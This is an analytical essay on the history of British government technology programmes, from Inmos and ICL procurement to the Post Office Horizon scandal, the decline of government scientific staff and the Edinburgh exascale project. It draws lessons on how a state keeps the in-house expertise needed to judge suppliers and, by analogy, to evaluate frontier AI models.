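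Shore also asked why the government had not kept a golden share in Inmos, which would have let it block a foreign takeover. Ministers had kept one in most of the other companies they privatised. Tebbit answered that the state could hardly control a company it had sold to another company, and that he did not want a share in Thorn EMI. This was true of the deal he had chosen, but he could have made controls a condition of any sale. By 1986 a minister told MPs that future ownership was "a matter for Thorn-EMI, not the Government" (Hansard, 1986). SGS-Thomson bought Inmos three years later, though Bristol's cluster of chip designers survived the sale.

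### The Edinburgh supercomputer

The exascale project was about five years old when Labour shelved it. A working group started on the business case in March 2019 and finished a first draft that August, according to a timeline by Mark Parsons, the director of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre. Two government reviews followed. In March 2023 the Conservative Chancellor announced £900 million for an exascale computer and for AI research machines, and in October the government chose Edinburgh as the site. The computer was due to start running in 2025, according to Data Center Dynamics' *University of Edinburgh’s vice chancellor lobbies politicians to restore exascale supercomputer funding*.

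Andrew Griffith, then a science minister, told MPs in March 2024 that the government had "committed" the £900 million and was investing £300 million of it in AI machines elsewhere, according to UK Parliament's *ICT* (2024). That left £600 million for a computer expected to cost £800 million. In a written answer that UK Parliament published on 25 July, after the election, a Labour minister said the programme's business case still needed approval. So 16 months after the announcement, neither government had given final approval for the funding.

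Labour stopped the project a week later. The new Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, had just claimed to have found a £22 billion shortfall in the public finances (Times Higher Education, *Edinburgh supercomputer cancellation ‘is science’s HS2 moment’*, 2024). Kyle later said in evidence to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee (*Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2024) that he could have taken £800 million from the rest of his budget, or carried on with "smoke and mirrors" and kept talking about a machine that nobody had paid for.

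Griffith argued in his defence (Hansard, 2024) that the money would have come through UKRI, which had nearly £9 billion a year and would have received more under the Conservative manifesto. His party's technology secretary had told UKRI's chief executive in writing that the project was a priority. Griffith also called it "a project that the Treasury never loved".

This is a reasonable account of a plan, but the plan relied on a bigger budget that the Conservatives could deliver only by winning an election. It doesn't support the later claim by another Conservative, Alan Mak, in Hansard's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2025), that the project was "fully funded". Kyle also exaggerated when he said the project had never existed. UKRI had started its formal approvals in March 2023 and the university had put up a building. UKRI described the project that September as "paused, not cancelled".

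UKRI turned out to be right. In June 2025 Reeves offered Edinburgh £750 million, only £50 million less than the plan Labour had shelved ten months earlier. This time the government did not promise an exascale machine and said the size would depend on value for money. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) also set out wider plans to invest up to £2 billion in computing.

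UKRI and Edinburgh began looking for a supplier only in July 2026, so the machine should enter service two to three years later than first planned. It will rely on graphics processors, chips that do many calculations at once. According to Parsons in EPCC's newsletter, one benefit of the delay is that researchers have had time to adapt their software to these chips.

### How much the elections mattered

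Inmos is the strongest case for blaming an election. Labour had founded the company, opposed the timing of the sale and wanted a veto over its future ownership, so a Labour government would probably have kept it for longer or sold it on different terms. Even so, the Conservatives took five years to sell it and waited until it made a profit. Shore also blamed the Treasury, but there is little evidence for this beyond his accusation.

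The Edinburgh project's main problem was Treasury funding. A re-elected Conservative government would have had to find the same money, and might have reduced or delayed the machine more quietly. The change of party made the funding gap easier to admit, because Kyle could blame his predecessors. An election ended the Ministry of Technology but had less effect on its policy. The Lighthill cuts came from expert advice and a research council's worries about its budget, and Alvey ended after a change of ministers within one party. Elections therefore explain some of these stops, but a programme safe from elections would still have been exposed to most of the other causes.

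Several of the decisions to stop programmes were defensible. Heath did not have to keep a ministry whose own officials had rejected one of the main reasons for creating it. Selling Inmos at a profit was a sensible use of public money, though giving up any say over the next owner made sense only if ministers did not mind the company going abroad. Kyle was right that announcing a project does not fund it, but he gave no date for a new decision. Since Labour soon agreed to spend nearly as much on a similar machine, a short public pause would have served the party better than shelving the project.

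The Lighthill cuts are the hardest to defend. It was reasonable to doubt that AI would soon be useful, and progress in speech recognition and translation was slow for decades afterwards. But the council acted on a two-month survey by someone outside the field, against the advice of its own specialists, and withdrew money from a leading team before other researchers could answer the published report. The council could have cut the grants gradually and kept some of the team together.

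The two research projects recovered at very different speeds. Edinburgh's supercomputing centre kept its staff, its building and a large power supply while ministers argued, thanks partly to years of investment by the university and a regional development fund. The government was able to revive the project in ten months. Many of Michie's colleagues had gone abroad, and British funders took almost a decade to try again.

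## How did reliance on one supplier weaken the state as a buyer?

ICL outlasted the ministry that created it. Heath's government kept buying ICL's computers on much the same terms, and so did the Labour government that followed. In a relationship this long, procurement capture can develop gradually without anyone choosing it.

### How ICL became the government's supplier

American companies, above all IBM, dominated the computer market of the 1960s. Martin Campbell-Kelly's history of ICL, written with unrestricted access to its archives, explains the company as the result of several mergers in response to the Americans, according to the LEO Computers Society's *ICL A Business and Technical History*. Tony Benn, the Minister of Technology, told MPs in June 1968 that his ministry had been working for more than three years towards a "strong British-owned" computer company (Hansard (1968)). The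 historian Mar Hicks adds a domestic reason, a shortage of the staff that departments wanted to run their computers.

The 1968 merger that created International Computers Limited (ICL) joined International Computers and Tabulators, which made business computers, to the computer division of English Electric. ICL employed 35,000 people and was the largest computer firm outside the United States, according to *The Industrial Reorganisation Corporation and the 1968 reorganisation of British manufacturing* (2019). The government took 10.5% of the shares, according to the Science Museum Group's *International Computers Limited*. As a shareholder, the state wanted ICL to win orders that, as a customer, it might have preferred to place elsewhere.

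ICL also inherited incompatible product lines, according to *A Brief History of ICL*. In the 1970s it launched a new range with its own operating system, VME. A department that wrote its tax or benefits programs for VME could not move them to an IBM machine without rewriting much of the code.

Departments bought most of their large computers from ICL by "single tender", which means asking only one company for an offer. David Howell, a minister in Heath's government, set out the rules in March 1971 (Hansard (1971)). A department that wanted a computer more powerful than Atlas, a British machine of the early 1960s, had to buy from ICL if the price, performance and delivery date were satisfactory. It could choose another manufacturer only in exceptional cases, where the "penalties of transferring" from that manufacturer's machines would be too great. For smaller computers, departments had to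 hold a competition unless they needed compatibility, in which case they could buy from a single firm.

Until then, the government had also allowed British machines to cost slightly more than foreign ones in those competitions. Howell dropped this price preference because it had "played no part" in winning contracts for British firms. So ICL benefited from the absence of rival bids instead. Kenneth Baker, who later championed Alvey, told the Commons that 15 of the 21 contracts for general-purpose and administrative computers that the government awarded between April 1971 and June 1972 went to ICL by single tender (Hansard (1972)). Another minister, Christopher Chataway, called the policy "an important part of the support needed by the company" (Hansard (1973)).

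The rules required officials to decide whether ICL's price was satisfactory without other offers to compare it with. An official who has recently run computers from several manufacturers can probably make a good estimate. After ten years of buying from one company, fewer officials have that experience, and the rest have to rely on the company's own figures. Each new program and newly trained operator also makes it more expensive to switch suppliers. Howell's rules allowed for this cost only as a reason to let a few departments stay with ICL's competitors, and did nothing to stop it from building up for ICL's own customers.

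Labour kept much the same system in 1977 and listed the ICL models it covered, though departments could still use several small machines instead of a large one if that was more efficient (Hansard (1977)). International trade rules ended the preference. A European directive on public purchasing exempted computers only until the end of 1980, and the minister Paul Channon told MPs that the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade also required a change (Hansard (1979)). One MP warned Channon that Britain could lose its ability to make mainframes, the large computers that ran government offices, as a result. The preference stopped on 31 December 1980 (Hansard (1980)). Thatcher's ministers might well have dropped it anyway, but they did not justify the change by saying departments had been getting poor computers.

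### The rescue and the sale to Fujitsu

Less than three months later, ICL was close to collapse. In March 1981 the government guaranteed £200 million of its bank loans, and a new chairman and managing director soon took over. A recession and a strong pound had already hurt ICL while the preference was still in force, so losing the preference was probably not the main cause. But after twelve years of favoured orders, ICL still couldn't get through a bad recession without help.

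If ICL had closed, government offices would have been left with computers that few other companies could maintain. This gave ministers another reason to save it, one that had little to do with industrial policy. A buyer in this position may have to rescue its supplier even if it thinks the supplier doesn't deserve it.

ICL survived, partly by turning to the Japanese company Fujitsu for advanced chips. According to Archives of IT, the British telecommunications company STC bought ICL in 1984, and Fujitsu bought 80% of ICL in 1990. Government departments now depended on a foreign-owned supplier, after the state had spent two decades supporting a British alternative to foreign computer makers.

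### Was there a good case for preferring ICL?

Supporters of the policy thought it gave Britain a secure supply of computers, a skilled workforce and a counterweight to IBM. The last of these is their best argument. If departments had bought on price and performance alone, many would probably have chosen IBM and become just as dependent on it, with less influence over the company. But ICL was a useful counterweight only while it could compete, and guaranteed orders gave it less reason to. Kelsey, citing the computing historian James Sumner, writes that Labour's technology policies in the 1960s weakened Britain's challenge to American computing. This is only modest evidence against ICL, because Kelsey makes the claim in a single sentence and doesn't separate the merger from the rest of Labour's policy.

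The policy did better on supply. Customs officials began using a mainframe to collect value added tax (VAT) in 1973, and forty years later the main VAT database still ran on ICL's VME software. It handled £99.6 billion of revenue in 2011–12 and was available 100% of the time in four of the last five months of that year, according to the National Audit Office's *The HMRC VAT service* (2013). But the supply depended on one company choosing to continue it. In 2007 Fujitsu announced that it would stop supporting the then-current version of VME in 2020, because people who could write code for it were becoming scarce.

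ICL helped build skills in Britain. BCS's *ICL a British flagship* recounts that many of its employees were or became well-known figures in the industry. But while they were at ICL they worked for the seller, so the government still needed its own people who could question them.

### Paying too much and not being able to tell

A buyer that relies on one company may pay too much or get worse equipment, but it can correct this at the next purchase if it can still recognise a bad deal. It may also lose the ability to judge what it has bought, which is harder to put right. The government probably overpaid ICL, but it is difficult to say by how much because it often asked no other company for a price.

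A buyer can be stuck with a supplier and still understand its own system. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, could not easily replace Fujitsu on its VAT computers because only a few large companies could support them. But HMRC had an internal team that could tell whether the computers were working. The audit office found this team "very experienced and knowledgeable", though it expected such people to become harder to find.

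HMRC was much worse at judging cost. It gave the auditors its financial data so late that they could not verify what the VAT service cost. The Public Accounts Committee later criticised HMRC over Aspire, its main computing contract, on which Fujitsu was a leading subcontractor. Ten years after signing it, HMRC still could not properly assess the contract's value and risks, according to UK Parliament's *Managing and replacing the Aspire contract report published*. While preparing to replace Aspire, HMRC identified a 25% skills gap in its computing workforce, according to the National Audit Office's *Replacing the Aspire contract* (2016).

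### Horizon

The Post Office's Horizon system did far more damage. It began in 1996 as a project to pay welfare benefits and automate post office counters. The government used the Private Finance Initiative, under which a company pays for a system, owns it and recovers its money by charging for the service. ICL's subsidiary ICL Pathway won the contract.

The social security department was already in a court dispute with ICL over another project. Mann's *Memo from Chris Mann to Peter Crahan and others* records that officials nevertheless drafted a line for their minister, who was due to meet Fujitsu's chairman, expressing confidence that ICL Pathway would "deliver a successful result". The line was more diplomacy than technical judgement, but it suggests that departments find it hard to be frank about a supplier they depend on. The government abandoned the benefits part of the project in 1999.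 Stotles' *The Fujitsu Post Office Contract* reports that the state-owned Post Office kept the rest and signed its own agreement that July without a new competition.

Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most Post Office branches, had to cover any shortfall in their accounts. When Horizon showed a shortfall, either the subpostmaster had made a mistake or taken the money, or the system was wrong. Finding the cause meant checking detailed transaction records and the list of known software faults, and Fujitsu held both. The Post Office asked Fujitsu for the data, and Fujitsu employees gave evidence for the prosecution in court. BTW Media's *Fujitsu Horizon and the supplier record behind a public accounting scandal* explains that Fujitsu controlled technical evidence the prosecutions depended on, although it did not prosecute anyone itself.

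The courts made this worse by presuming that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't. A subpostmaster could rarely get that evidence, because it was in Fujitsu's files. In 2019, when Horizon had been in use for about twenty years, the High Court heard from independent experts who had examined Fujitsu's error records, and it ruled that bugs in the system could cause false shortfalls.

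In the first volume of the public inquiry's final report, published in July 2025, the chairman, Wyn Williams, found that a number of Post Office employees "knew or, at the very least, should have known" that the original Horizon could make errors (reproduced in Jones, 2025, *Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry Report vol 1*). Fujitsu therefore did not simply mislead a customer who knew no better. Managers at Fujitsu also knew about the flaws, and both organisations maintained a fiction that the data was accurate, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*.

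The Post Office had warnings, but it also had years of convictions and its own reputation to defend, so a lack of expertise can't fully explain what happened. Relying on Fujitsu made the warnings easier to ignore, because the Post Office could point to the supplier's assurance that the system worked. If it had had its own engineers with direct access to the error records, that excuse would have been much weaker, though managers might still not have acted on what the engineers found.

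According to the inquiry, about 1,000 people were prosecuted and 50 to 60 of them were not convicted. That leaves roughly 940 to 950 convictions, which some reports round up to 1,000. Williams also found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened to them (The Independent, *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*).

Sir Wyn Williams has not published the volumes that should explain who told whom about the faults. In July 2026, he wrote in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (Williams, 2026) that the remaining five were still "some months away" and that he would publish them together. He was still sending warning letters to the people and organisations he expects to criticise, who have a right to reply before publication. At the end of November, police said their investigation was focusing on 15 suspects, according to headlines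 collected in NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News*.

### Fujitsu's public contracts since the scandal

Fujitsu has apologised for its role and says it will contribute to compensation, but the amount depends on the final report. *Post Office scandal* (Lloyd, 2026) reports that the victims had received more than £1.7 billion by October 2026.

In January 2024 Fujitsu promised to pause bidding for government work, with large exceptions that included existing customers and cases of "an agreed need for Fujitsu skills" (Good Law Project, *IT firm behind Post Office scandal bags government contracts*). Fujitsu says it has since declined to bid for 49 government tenders. It still earned £453 million from public contracts in the year to April 2025, 1% more than the year before (City AM, *Fujitsu rakes in more public sector work after Post Office scandal*).

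Much of this money is hard for the government to withhold. On 19 June 2025 HMRC awarded Fujitsu two contracts, together worth about £282 million, without a competition. The larger, for £220.3 million, covers applications that run on Fujitsu's equipment in Fujitsu's data centres. HMRC explained in *Data Centre Services & Project Services* (2025) that no other company could take over the applications until HMRC had moved them out. The other contract pays for hosting the system that collects income tax through Self Assessment, which runs on a modern version of VME that belongs to Fujitsu. The service is therefore "technically only available from Fujitsu", according to HMRC's *Hosting provision for the Computerised Environment for Self-Assessment (CESA)* (2025).

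The government had stopped favouring ICL more than 44 years earlier. The old preference was only partly to blame for this, because Self Assessment only began in the 1990s and later officials could have chosen differently. But their organisation already had ICL systems and people who knew how to run them, so the dependence could outlive the policy that started it.

In a letter to MPs in January 2026, Paul Patterson, the director of Fujitsu's British company, wrote that all of its government contracts "were awarded in the competitive tendering process" and that the extensions were lawful (Beyond the Vote, *Letter from the Director of Fujitsu relating to government contract extensions*, 2026). The original agreements may have been competitively tendered, but HMRC's own notices describe the June 2025 awards as new contracts with a single bidder. Those awards can still be lawful, because the rules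 let a supplier keep its customer through direct awards when no other company can do the work.

The Post Office used a similar argument in November 2025, when it extended its Horizon contract with Fujitsu to March 2027 for £41 million. It said in *1 Year Extension of the Horizon Services Agreement* (2025) that it could not "simply hand this system over to another supplier" because Horizon was too old and complex. It had already tried to move Horizon out of Fujitsu's data centres but gave up for technical and financial reasons, The Stack reported. The contract's total value has risen from about £847 million to £2.48 billion, though this doesn't prove overcharging because the later figure covers many more years of service.

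### What a buyer has to keep for itself

A buyer can often avoid overpaying by inviting rival bids. To keep its own judgement, it needs some things that it cannot leave to a supplier:

- Engineers on its own payroll who know the system in detail. HMRC had these for VAT. Some of them also need recent experience of competing products, or they can say whether a system works but not whether it is worth the price.
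- Direct access to transaction records and fault logs. The Post Office had to ask Fujitsu, much as AISI has to ask AI companies for access to their models.
- Tests that its own staff design and run, so that a supplier's assurance is never the only evidence that a system works.
- The documents, data and legal rights that another company would need to take over. The buyer has to secure these when it signs the first contract, because it has much less bargaining power later.
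- A way for its engineers to report faults to someone who has no stake in the system's reputation. The Post Office's managers had every reason to hope that Horizon was sound.

All of this costs money even in years when nothing goes wrong, so a department looking for savings will be tempted to cut it. The harm from cutting it becomes clear when the buyer tries to change supplier. The Post Office has hired the consulting company Accenture to run Horizon day to day and help build its replacement. According to the Post Office's *Horizon Replacement Programme*, Fujitsu is to hand over "knowledge, ways of working and key people", but to Accenture rather than to the Post Office. Unless the Post Office also builds up its own technical team, it will have changed supplier without getting much better at judging a supplier's work.

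## Why did the state lose its skilled computing staff?

A department needs its own engineers to judge its suppliers, and for some decades after the war the British state had plenty of them. Some left because they grew tired of waiting for decisions. Others knew the work well but left because they could not get equal pay or promotion. Later governments cut scientific posts and moved whole laboratories, with their staff, into the private sector.

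### Turing and the ACE

Turing joined the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) in October 1945 as the only member of the section that was to design the ACE. He finished a detailed proposal by the end of the year, and the laboratory's executive committee approved the project in March 1946. Turing and a small group then wrote a library of programs for the unbuilt machine.

Construction of the computer went badly. NPL's mathematics division had desk calculators and punched-card equipment but little experience of electronics, so the Post Office's research station took on the engineering. Tommy Flowers, who was in charge there, had built the wartime code-breaking computer Colossus, and few people anywhere were better qualified. But the Post Office had its own priorities, and by early 1947 it had produced little hardware.

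Turing's colleagues began work on a small trial machine, the Test Assembly. NPL's director, Charles Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist, halted it in 1947 and let Manchester University take the lead, according to a timeline in the University of Auckland's *Alan Turing*. Manchester had a computer running in 1948 and Cambridge in 1949. NPL's Pilot ACE ran its first program in May 1950, according to Archives of IT's *75 years since*. It was at best the third British machine of its kind, although it came from one of the earliest detailed designs for a computer.

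By then Turing had left for Manchester. The National Museum of Computing's *The Pilot Model ACE (3)* attributes his departure to the decision to build a smaller machine than he had designed. *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook* describes him as depressed and angry about NPL and about losing a race against time. The two explanations are compatible, since building a smaller machine was one way to get something finished. The Scrapbook also partly blames Turing, who could have secured his reputation by writing up his computing ideas in 1947 but had moved on to thinking about artificial intelligence.

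Pay hardly features in these accounts. NPL lost Alan Turing, its most original designer, because it could not get his machine built, but it kept enough good people to finish without him. Donald Davies, who later invented packet switching, and Jim Wilkinson were central to building the Pilot ACE, which had a range of uses.

### The women who ran the government's computers

Turing's 1945 proposal promised to reduce the "human brake" on computing by moving the operator's work into the machine. Hicks (2009) observes in the doctoral thesis *Compiling Inequalities* that human labour still limited computing at other stages. Offices still needed people to prepare the data, run the machines and fix what went wrong, and in the civil service most of them were women.

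Women had operated Colossus during the war. Until 1946 the civil service made most women resign when they married, and even after it dropped that rule it treated machine work as a job for young women who would not stay long. It created separate grades for them, from machine operator up to chief machine operator. The managers who decided what the machines were for belonged to the executive grades, which had their own career ladder.

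In 1954 the government agreed to give women in most white-collar grades equal pay, phased in over several years. It left out the machine grades, which became known as the "excluded grades". Almost everyone in them was a woman, so officials could argue that there was no men's wage to match, and the jobs could stay badly paid simply because women did them.

As computers became more important, departments wanted managers, usually young men, to control them. In *Britain’s Sexist Campaign to Sell Computers*, Hicks describes a woman whose employer thought she had "a good brain and a special flair" for the work. She trained some newly hired men, who soon became managers, and her employer then demoted her to an assistant position below them.

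The policy didn't produce a stable replacement workforce. Hicks describes high turnover in the 1960s and a "brain drain" within Britain. Men who wanted to become managers often saw machine work as a detour, and those who became good at it could earn more in industry. The women who already had the skills had little chance of promotion. The machine grades covered operators rather than programmers, so the pay rule can't fully explain the shortage of programmers. But experienced operators were obvious candidates to train as programmers, and departments made little use of them.

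Hicks connects this shortage to the creation of ICL. Officials had too few staff they trusted to run computers, so they wanted to concentrate the work in large central installations that a small group of managers could control. This meant they wanted a British supplier of very large machines, so they encouraged the industry to merge into one company. Hicks argues that the government over-centralised both its own computing and the industry, and lost skills in the process.

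Historians who emphasise American competition have a simpler explanation. IBM had a much bigger home market and could spread its development costs over far more machines. Kelsey argues more generally that the post-war United States had industrial power that no medium-sized country could match. Other European manufacturers, which British civil service grades did not affect, struggled too. In 1964 the American company General Electric bought into the computer businesses of Bull in France and Olivetti in Italy.

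Hicks accepts that American competition and the failure to sell British machines abroad mattered, but calls the labour problems a "critical, and unrecognized" obstacle. That is plausible for government departments, where Hicks has the most evidence, and less convincing for the industry as a whole. The publisher's summary of *Programmed Inequality* describes the British computer industry as "all but extinct" by 1974, although ICL launched its new range of mainframes that year. Better treatment of the women who ran its computers would probably have made the state a more capable user and buyer, but it is much more doubtful that it would have saved ICL.

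### What the fall from 18,000 to 7,300 counts

Most of the women in Hicks's study did not belong to the scientific civil service, a separate career for people who worked in government laboratories. That service shrank from about 18,000 people to 7,300, according to figures Kelsey takes from Ledgerwood (2023), in *We lost a type of job for a type of person*.

As Ledgerwood points out, the number stayed at around 18,000 from 1967 until 1980, so it is misleading to date the fall from the late 1960s. Ministers told MPs it was 18,550 in October 1975 and 17,330 in October 1980 (Hansard, 1981). A later answer put it at 16,547 in April 1981 (Hansard, 1981). Nearly all of the fall therefore came under the Conservative governments of the 1980s and 1990s.

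Fewer than half of these people were graduates. The largest groups around 1980 were the 6,223 people in the defence research establishments and the 2,278 at the Meteorological Office. Five industrial laboratories, including NPL, together had 1,666. The count also included forensic scientists and fisheries researchers. These totals include the computing specialists at NPL and in the defence laboratories, but the published figures don't list them separately.

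The 1997 figure of 7,300 scientists in the whole civil service is harder to interpret. It seems too low if statisticians were still counting scientists at the Defence Evaluation and Research Agency (DERA), which ran the military laboratories, in the same way. *Private Success, Public Problems* (Mainelli, 1997) reports that DERA had more than 12,000 employees in the mid-1990s. Many were support staff, but the Ministry of Defence had employed almost 10,000 scientific staff in 1981.

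Part of the fall by 1997 was probably due to a change in grade labels. From April 1996 each department and agency set its own grades, and the Government Statistical Service's *Civil Service Statistics 1997* (1998) explains that publishing numbers for individual grades was no longer feasible. A count based on the old scientific grades would miss anyone whose employer had moved them to a new scale. A real loss followed in 2001, when most of DERA's staff left the civil service.

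The state also lost staff before 1997. In "prior options" reviews, officials considered whether the state needed a laboratory's work at all and, if it did, whether to sell the laboratory, contract the work out or merge the laboratory with another body. The government sold the National Engineering Laboratory in 1995 and the Laboratory of the Government Chemist in 1996 (Hansard (1999)). It sold the Building Research Establishment in 1997, which moved about 630 people out of the civil service.

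Some scientists left before their laboratories were sold. In April 1994 the Labour MP Michael Connarty tabled a Commons motion, *Threat To Government Research Laboratories*, with figures for two of the laboratories. Three years after ministers had marked the National Engineering Laboratory for privatisation, it had 286 scientists and engineers left, fewer than half the original number. At Warren Spring, an environmental laboratory, 82 of 160 scientists transferred to the new organisation. Connarty opposed privatisation and did not separate resignations from redundancies. Either way, a laboratory that loses half its scientists before a sale has lost much of what the buyer is paying for, and a government that later changes its mind can't simply rehire them.

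### What changed in the job

Ledgerwood interviewed 19 scientists, mainly about life at the Royal Aircraft Establishment in Farnborough and the Building Research Establishment in Watford. Those who joined under the old system describe modest salaries that had little to do with performance, and almost everyone received the annual pay rise. In return they had secure jobs, excellent equipment and considerable freedom in how they worked. They could publish their results, and promotion depended more on ability than on whether a post was vacant. An exceptional researcher could reach a senior grade without managing anyone.

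The government had a practical reason to pay for this research. Sarah Herbert, who worked on materials at Farnborough, told Ledgerwood that it gave the Ministry of Defence "intelligent customer status", meaning the ministry knew enough about a technology to judge what defence companies were trying to sell it. Scientists also took temporary posts in Whitehall, so ministers' advisers included people who had recently worked in a laboratory.

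Lord Rothschild's 1971 report proposed treating government departments as customers and their laboratories as contractors, and Heath's government adopted the arrangement. The change was slow at first. In the 1980s and 1990s the laboratories introduced targets, timesheets and charges for floor space, and some brought in managers from business who did not know the technology. Susan James, an acoustics specialist whose part of Farnborough eventually became a private company, had to account for every six minutes of her day. Laboratories now recorded experts without a current contract as overheads.

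This made it harder to train the next expert. James had learned her job from a senior colleague who spent hours with her in the laboratory, and she told Ledgerwood that no customer would pay enough to cover such teaching. New recruits could also see that a narrow specialism was risky, because the job might disappear with the contract. During the reorganisations, many older experts took early retirement or redundancy. Mike Westby, who stayed in government, said his organisation had lost "a generation of experts" and was still trying to replace them.

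The old laboratories weren't always good at research. Westby's section went years without trying a useful way of measuring airflow because two older colleagues had attempted it in about 1973 and failed. A new physics graduate who hadn't yet come to believe it was impossible built the equipment and made it work. Paul Cannon, a physicist, thought tighter management had greatly reduced poor work but had also driven out a few extraordinarily able people who needed more freedom.

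Ledgerwood found many of the interviewees through other interviewees, and people often remember their early careers fondly. Most of the interviewees worked in physical sciences and engineering rather than computing. But their complaints about timesheets and lost mentors are specific, and some came from people who benefited from the changes. Several who became managers enjoyed the new freedom to make decisions, and one said he won promotions he would not have got in the civil service.

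### From Malvern to QinetiQ

One of the state's strongest computing groups was at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a defence laboratory in Malvern. In 1970 its members produced the first working compiler for the programming language Algol 68. In the 1980s they designed VIPER, a microprocessor for safety-critical equipment, and tried to prove mathematically that the design was correct. Few people in government were better placed to judge whether a supplier's computer system was safe.

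In April 1991 Malvern and three other establishments became the Defence Research Agency, which still belonged to the ministry but operated more like a business. It began with 12,027 staff and had 11,267 by October 1992, when its chief executive, John Chisholm, was proposing to cut about 2,000 more (Hansard (1992)). But Chisholm later told MPs that the number of scientists at Malvern had "grown significantly" (Hansard (1995)). Some of them may have come from other sites that the agency was running down, and Chisholm had his own record to defend, but his answer suggests that not every technical group shrank.

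The agency became DERA in 1995, and in 2001 the ministry divided it. About three-quarters of the staff went to a new company, QinetiQ, which took over most of the work at Malvern. Research budgets had been falling since the end of the Cold War. AFCEA, an American association for defence electronics, reported that the ministry hoped to save money and preserve the expertise by letting QinetiQ find commercial customers and learn from commercial technology. A director of QinetiQ described the move as "pretty irrevocable". The government floated the company on the stock market in 2006 but kept a special share, a safeguard it had refused to keep in Inmos.

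The remaining quarter stayed in the civil service as the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). It kept the most sensitive research, including nuclear, chemical and biological work, which ministers could not easily hand to a company with shareholders. The ministry also needed advisers who were not competing for its contracts. QinetiQ's engineers might know as much as Dstl's, but they could hardly give impartial advice about a bid from QinetiQ or a rival.

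Dstl's staff numbers have been fairly stable. It had 3,720 staff in April 2013, according to the Ministry of Defence (2013). That was 20 more than at the start of a period in which the ministry cut about a quarter of its civilian posts outside Dstl and its other trading bodies. But the work changed. Steve Rooks, who moved from DERA to Dstl, told Ledgerwood that academic publishing "stopped overnight". Managers told the scientists that their job was now to be an intelligent customer and bring together knowledge from elsewhere. This saved money and gave Dstl a clear purpose, but it took away one of the main attractions of the job. It also made it hard for the scientists to remain good judges of research for long, because they were no longer doing any.

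The ministry could still hire the people who went to QinetiQ, but it had to agree a contract before asking them a question, and it was less confident that the answer would be impartial.

### How much did pay matter?

Pay clearly mattered to the women in the machine grades, because the government chose to exclude them from equal pay. It also helps explain why the men who replaced them so often moved to industry. Promotion mattered too, since a woman who could never manage the computer centre had a reason to leave even if her salary was fair.

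There is less evidence that low pay drove people out of the laboratories. The Government Statistical Service estimated that 2.6% of white-collar civil servants resigned in 1996–97, compared with more than 6% in 1989–90. Resignations made up 32% of departures in 1996–97, while early retirements, severance and transfers to other employers made up 40%. These figures cover everyone from clerks to senior officials, not just laboratory staff, and few people resign when jobs are scarce elsewhere. Still, the figures suggest that more people left in those years because of government decisions than because of better offers.

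Scientists also seem willing to give up some income for work they enjoy. *You don't need a weatherman to know which way the wind blows* cites a 2004 American study by Scott Stern, which found that researchers in effect accept lower wages to do science. Vic Crisp, a building scientist, told Ledgerwood that many of his colleagues were "very bright" but not driven by money.

But interviews with people who spent decades in government are bound to favour this explanation. Anyone who left after two years for a much higher salary was unlikely to be in Ledgerwood's sample. Computing specialists also had more choice of employer than an expert on timber decay, since banks, manufacturers and software companies all wanted them. For such staff, including those AISI now recruits, interesting work probably makes up for a moderate pay gap but not a very large one.

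The old scientific civil service could pay less than industry because it offered security, freedom and a respected career. The reforms of the 1980s and 1990s took away much of that without bringing most scientists' pay up to commercial levels. Higher salaries might have kept some scientists, but they would not have got Turing's computer built or given James time to train a successor.

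## Do lessons from building computers apply to testing AI?

Turing's computer had to work, and ICL's mainframes and Inmos's chips also had to sell. AISI only has to know enough about frontier models to judge them. It doesn't have to build one or win customers from the companies that do, so a country that can't make the best AI may still be able to test it. If the old programmes failed because Britain was too small to win their markets, AISI has little to learn from them.

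This objection is right about some of the record, since no reform of Whitehall would have given ICL a home market the size of IBM's. But other failures were of judgement rather than competition. The Post Office took Fujitsu's word that Horizon worked, and departments couldn't tell whether ICL's prices were fair. Poor judgement also helps to explain the two most notorious civil projects of the period, Concorde and a new type of nuclear reactor.

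### Who checked the reactor?

The economist David Henderson had advised the Treasury and then been chief economist at the Ministry of Aviation, so he knew how officials had handled Concorde. In 1977 he published a cost-benefit analysis of Concorde and the advanced gas-cooled reactor (AGR), a British design for nuclear power stations. Kelsey recounts that Henderson called them "two of the three worst civil investment decisions in the history of mankind". He estimated a loss of more than twelve times what British universities were then spending on research and development.

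Henderson blamed state engineers' hold over the advice ministers received and a code of good manners that kept officials' doubts from spreading. Officials seldom shared information between departments, and they gave advice anonymously, so nobody had to answer for being wrong.

The reactor is the better example. In 1965 the government had to choose a design for a new power station, Dungeness B. The Atomic Energy Authority, which had designed the AGR, assessed the bids with the state electricity company, and they found the AGR cheaper than its American rivals. Alec Cairncross, head of the Government Economic Service, suspected bias. Treasury officials wondered why an American reactor should cost so much to build in Britain, but felt they lacked the technical knowledge to challenge the assessment. The Ministry of Power's scientific advisers might have challenged it, but the electricity company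 refused to give them the figures. Other officials in the ministry feared that the design of the AGR's pressure vessel was unfinished, but the Treasury never heard about this.

The Dungeness B nuclear power station was due to open in 1970. The builders finished it in 1983, at more than double the planned cost after adjusting for inflation, and no foreign country ever bought an advanced gas-cooled reactor. The government had commissioned an evaluation before committing itself, but had let the designer help carry it out. Even an independent evaluation might not have been enough, because James Callaghan, then Chancellor, overruled the Treasury's doubts to avoid harming the reactor's chances of export.

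Kelsey, who went through the government's files, agrees with much of Henderson's account of the 1950s and 1960s but disagrees with Henderson's claim that Whitehall learned nothing. In 1971 Heath set up the Central Policy Review Staff, a small unit that advised the whole Cabinet and had no projects of its own to defend. Its first head, Lord Rothschild, told ministers that Concorde was "a commercial disaster". The manufacturers later asked for £150 million to develop an improved version and proposed building 100 aircraft by 1982. Rothschild's unit and four departments rejected the case and recommended building only fourteen aircraft for commercial use. Kelsey regards this as a sensible, disguised cancellation.

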